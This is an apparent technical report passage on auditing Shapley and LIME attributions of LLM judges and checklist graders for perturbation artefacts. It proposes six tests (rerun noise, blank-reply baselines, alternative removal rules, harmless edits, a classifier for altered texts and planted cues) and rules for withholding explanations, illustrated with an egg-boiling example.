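Attribution over checks can identify an omission, which highlighting the response cannot do because there is no text to highlight. In the storage example, when a report leaves out that logging is off, check 5 gets all of the attribution for the failure.

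A check's Shapley value does not show which passage, if any, made the judge answer no. The formula uses only the answer, and the judge may have given it for a bad reason. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model write two responses to each of 493 medical conversations, one to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small, older model. But if such a judge answers no to both responses, and the answers to the other checks are the same, the check gets the same share of the failure for the response that satisfies the criterion as for the one that violates it.

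To find the passage, someone has to edit the response and ask the decisive check again. The false sentence about the backup account is an obvious place to start. Deleting it may leave a gap that affects the judge's answer, so this step brings back the risk of a perturbation artefact.

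## Auditing one explanation for perturbation artefacts

Each check described so far catches some artefacts and misses others, so a user deciding how much of a single explanation to believe needs several of them together.

### Published audits and checklists

The closest published audit, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026), concerns classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. It lists rules that network records must obey. For example, a maximum cannot be smaller than the mean, and only TCP connections can have TCP flags. LIME's altered records can break such rules, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME samples records and repaired the sampled records before the classifier scored them. Their audit has six parts: agreement with the effects of replacing features, stability over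 repeated runs, stability under attack, agreement between methods, usefulness for choosing features, and computation required.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the question (such as which output and units the attributions refer to), the method and the evidence. The evidence items include a test with randomised model weights or training labels, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. Sarpong and Commey recommend more than one measure because earlier work found that the method ranked highest on one faithfulness measure often ranked lowest on another. But the checklist mostly covers reporting, and a study could complete every item and still present an artefact.

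A short search found no study that applies several such tests to a grader, so the combination of six tests below is this report's own.

This example uses invented scores for the reply from the opening section, "Boil the egg for ten minutes. Then cool it in cold water." A judge answers ten yes/no checks and reports the share passed. The full reply scores 0.90, the first sentence alone 0.80, the second alone 0.20 and a blank reply 0.60. The Shapley values are 0.45 for the first sentence and −0.15 for the second, so the second sentence appears to lower the grade.

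### Noise and the blank reply

The first test repeats each score. Asgari and colleagues found that up to 3.2% of a judge's answers changed on a plain rerun. If a check gets a yes with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of each answer is half that, or 0.016 if 3.2% of answers change. The share of ten independent checks passed then has a variance of 0.0016 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

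Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.013. With two units, a Shapley value has the same standard deviation as each average, so noise cannot explain a value of −0.15. LIME and Kernel SHAP sample the altered copies of a long answer at random, so the user should also repeat the whole calculation with new samples.

Repeatable attributions can still be wrong. In six of the twelve LIME comparisons by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard LIME chose the same top features in every run. With the new sampling and repairs, the average overlap between runs in those six comparisons fell from 1 to 0.575, so the perfect repeatability depended on which altered records LIME used.

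The second test calculates how much the blank reply contributes. Its score lowers each attribution by v(∅)/n, which is 0.30 here. It also helps to calculate the blank score at which an attribution would be zero:

$$b_i^*=v(\varnothing)+n\,\phi_i$$

The first sentence's attribution would fall to zero at a blank score of 0.60 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.50, which is above the top of the judge's scale, so no possible blank score could make it negative. The second sentence's attribution is zero at a blank score of 0.30, so the sentence appears harmful only because the judge gives an empty page more than that.

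### Three ways to remove a sentence

The third test repeats the calculation with two other removal rules. One replaces the sentence with a placeholder, and the other replaces it with a fluent filler sentence, such as "An egg is easy to cook at home."

This filler, unlike the neutral infills of Mihaila and colleagues, should stay on the subject without answering the question. If it gave another correct cooking time, the first sentence would seem unimportant.

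| Removal rule | First kept | Second kept | Neither kept | Attribution of first | Attribution of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Placeholder | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Filler | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The first sentence has a positive attribution under every rule and stays 0.50 to 0.60 ahead of the second. The second sentence changes sign.

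Sarpong and Commey suggest that, before concluding that two explanations disagree, users confirm that both explain the same output in the same units, compare their value functions and reference points, and measure their approximation errors. Here the output and units are the same and the calculations are exact. The differences come from the value function. One rule measures what a sentence adds to a shorter reply, another what it adds to a reply with a marked gap, and the third what it adds to a reply with filler.

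Agreement between rules is better evidence when the rules damage the text in different ways. Deletion and the placeholder both leave "Then cool it in cold water" with nothing for "it" to refer to. The filler mentions an egg, which may be why the second sentence scores higher when the filler is used.

### Edits that should not change the grade

The fourth test is to make harmless edits to the full reply, such as writing "10" for "ten" or "chill" for "cool". Suppose the average scores of the original and five edited versions have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores of incomplete copies vary as much with wording, so does each attribution when the reply is divided into two units. An attribution smaller than about 0.06, or two standard deviations, could then be due to wording alone. When a language model writes the edits, its polish may also raise the scores. Double rewriting addresses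 this problem.

The user can test the placeholder's effect more directly by inserting one between the two sentences and removing nothing. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the placeholder has lowered it by 0.10 although all the original information is still there. If every placeholder lowers the score by 0.10, both attributions are 0.10 too high. Subtracting the excess leaves 0.60 for the first sentence and zero for the second, so the second sentence's positive attribution in the placeholder row may be entirely an artefact.

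The user can also edit the reply, explain it again and check whether the same unit still ranks first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on text classifiers in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, using leave-one-out to find the most important word before and after each edit. BERT's predicted label stayed the same in 99% of cases, but its most important word changed in 47.5%. The most important word changed in 8.3% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model. In a separate comparison on 180 texts, LIME was less stable than leave-one-out, with changes in 74% of cases compared with 59%.

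Deleting words changed the word ranked most important in 83% of cases for BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, while replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into German and back changed it in only about 3%. An audit should therefore use synonyms or translation.

The stability of the larger models' explanations may also be partly an artefact. When several words tie for first place, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If removing any single word leaves a very confident model's output unchanged, every word scores zero and they always choose the leftmost, so the explanation is stable but uninformative.

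### A classifier for altered texts

Network records can be checked against explicit rules, but no such rules define an ordinary answer, so the fifth test trains a classifier to tell altered texts from real ones. The user collects perhaps 2,000 ordinary replies to similar questions, alters half of them and trains the classifier on most of the collection. The test replies should answer questions outside the training set, so that the classifier cannot rely on remembering particular replies. The user should report results separately for each removal rule and each number of missing units, because a reply without its last sentence may look normal even though a fragment would not.

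If half of the test texts are altered, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$a^*=\tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that real and altered texts give to any one set of texts. It also limits how much altering the text can change the average grade. For any grader with scores from 0 to 1, if x is a real text and x′ an altered one,

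$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x')]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\big|\le \mathrm{TV}=2a^*-1$$

If even the best possible classifier is right only 55% of the time, the average grade can change by at most 0.10. But a trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so low accuracy could also mean that the classifier is weak. The limit also applies only to the average, so the grade of a single reply could change by much more.

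High accuracy shows that the altered texts are recognisable, but it doesn't show that the grader reacts to what makes them recognisable. A classifier can detect every text containing a placeholder by searching for that string, which a grader might ignore. The classifier might also detect missing content. If nearly all real replies about hard-boiling an egg give a cooking time, a missing time is a good clue that a reply was altered, but a good grader should also mark the reply down for leaving it out.

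High accuracy means that a grader could treat altered texts differently from real ones, as Slack and colleagues' rigged classifiers did with altered data.

For the egg reply, suppose the classifier recognises blank replies every time, replies cut to a second sentence like "Then cool it in cold water" 94% of the time, and replies cut to their first sentence only 56% of the time. Then only the full reply and the first sentence alone are clearly similar to ordinary replies. They score 0.90 and 0.80, so adding the second sentence to the first raises the score by 0.10. This difference is more than twice its standard deviation due to wording, which is 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042.

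### Two planted cues

The sixth test is the planted-cue test proposed for judges, with the cue added as a third unit. Suppose "This answer was written in 1950" lowers the full reply's score by 0.15 and "Reference number 4471" has no effect. The user tests each cue separately and removes units by deleting them.

| Sentences of the reply kept | Effect of the date | Effect of the reference number |
|---|---|---|
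| Both | −0.15 | 0 |
| One (average) | −0.15 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Shapley value of the cue | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The explanation gives the date the correct sign but overstates its effect by two thirds. It also gives the reference number a value of −0.10, although the number has no effect on a reply with any content. This value comes from the row for empty replies, where a blank page scores 0.60 but a page with only a reference number scores 0.30 because it is no longer blank. Adding any text to a blank page brings the same penalty, which probably lowers the attributions of the two sentences as well.

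### Cost and when to withhold the explanation

With n units and m harmless edits, the audit needs scores for this many texts:

$$5\cdot 2^n+m-1$$

Each of the three removal rules requires a text for every subset of the units, but all three share the full reply. Each cue requires another text for every subset, and the inserted placeholder adds one more. For two sentences and five edits, the total is 24 texts, or 240 calls to the judge with ten runs each, whereas the original explanation needed four. The fifth test needs no calls to the judge. The total excludes the optional step of explaining edited replies.

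Ten sentences require 51,240 calls, but combining them into four parts reduces this to 840. The user can also start with the tests that need few calls and stop if they fail. Scoring the blank reply and inserting a placeholder requires only two texts besides the full reply.

A reasonable rule for withholding results has three parts:

1. Withhold the whole explanation if the cue with a known effect gets the wrong sign, or if the cue with no effect gets an attribution as large as the largest one in the reply.
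2. Withhold a unit's sign if it changes between removal rules, or if the attribution is smaller than that of the cue with no effect or than two standard deviations from wording.
3. Withhold the order of two units if it changes between removal rules, or if the gap between them is less than two standard deviations.

The egg explanation passes the first part. The user can report that the first sentence raises the grade and contributes more than the second, but should withhold the second sentence's attribution. The user can instead report that removing the second sentence lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80.

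These thresholds are conventions. About one in twenty units with no effect would pass the two-standard-deviation threshold by chance. Nobody has measured how often the full rule would withhold a correct explanation or allow a wrong one. Researchers could measure this by applying the rule to graders trained to respond to known features.

### The eight cases compared

The table compares the cases, including those that used text classifiers. The reference standard is what researchers compared the explanation or the underlying model against.

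| Case | Unit | Removal rule | Reference standard | Main artefact | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | Token | Mask token, deletion and others | Classifier retrained on masked texts | Arbitrary scores for unfamiliar text | Retrain, or recalibrate the outputs |
| Essay scores | Writing feature | Values from other essays | Scoring model's grades on held-out essays | Impossible combinations of features | Group related features |
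| Classroom scores | Sentence | Deletion | Random deletions of equal length | Broken dialogue | Match deletions by speaker and position |
| Translation scores | Word | Deletion or masking | Errors marked by people | Gap compared with an error | Plant or correct an error |
| Generated infills | Word | Text from a language model | Words highlighted by people | Generator's choices | Planted words, or another generator |
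| Reward models | Token, or a quality of the response | Mask token, or rewriting | Known effects, or an evenly divided reward | Low scores for fragments, or incidental edits | Rescore complete text, or rewrite twice |
| Prompted judges | Sentence | Deletion | Measured effect of a label | Noise and approved blanks | Repeat scores and plant cues |
| Checklist graders | Check | Shorter checklist | Planted flaws and human labels | Dependence between checks | Ask again with fewer checks |

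The checklist case is the easiest to audit because it needs no altered responses.

Repairing altered records, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues did, could also help with the essays. One of their rules requires a stored range to equal the maximum minus the minimum. Many of the features that Hemenway and Wolfe used are also calculated from simpler ones by fixed formulas, so software could mix only the simple features and then recalculate the rest. The recalculated features would no longer get their own attributions, and some mixtures of simple features would still be unrealistic.

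In the classroom case, Bueno and colleagues warn that deleting sentences may disturb judges more than fine-tuned graders, because language models learn from coherent text and rely on its flow. If so, an audit of one kind of grader would not apply to the other, even for the same transcript and deletions. For reward models, Koo and colleagues calculate attributions for every response during training, which is so many that they could audit only a sample.

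### What queries cannot decide

Querying a grader shows what score it gives an altered text, but not what score the text deserves. Someone has to decide what grade "Then cool it in cold water" should get, even with access to the grader's weights.

In a related result, El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two models get the same explanation if they respond identically to every input that obeys the rules and the explanation method queries only such inputs. The guarantee fails if even one query that breaks the rules affects the explanation, as happened with graders A and B, which received opposite attributions. The result also covers tests of explanations, so a deletion test that uses invalid inputs has the same weakness.

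Someone who receives only grades and explanations can check even less. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors who see a model's decisions and explanations only for randomly drawn cases. In their analysis, an explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around a case, so checking it requires other cases from that region. If a region contains one in a million ordinary cases, a random sample of a million will include one on average. The regions often shrink exponentially as the number of features grows, so the required sample soon becomes impractically large.

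Their definition covers LIME but, as they point out, not Shapley values. For text, the difficulty with LIME is extreme, because LIME uses copies of an answer with half the words missing, and a student or customer who collects ordinary graded answers would almost never see such text. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking such explanations requires an independent auditor with more access to the model.
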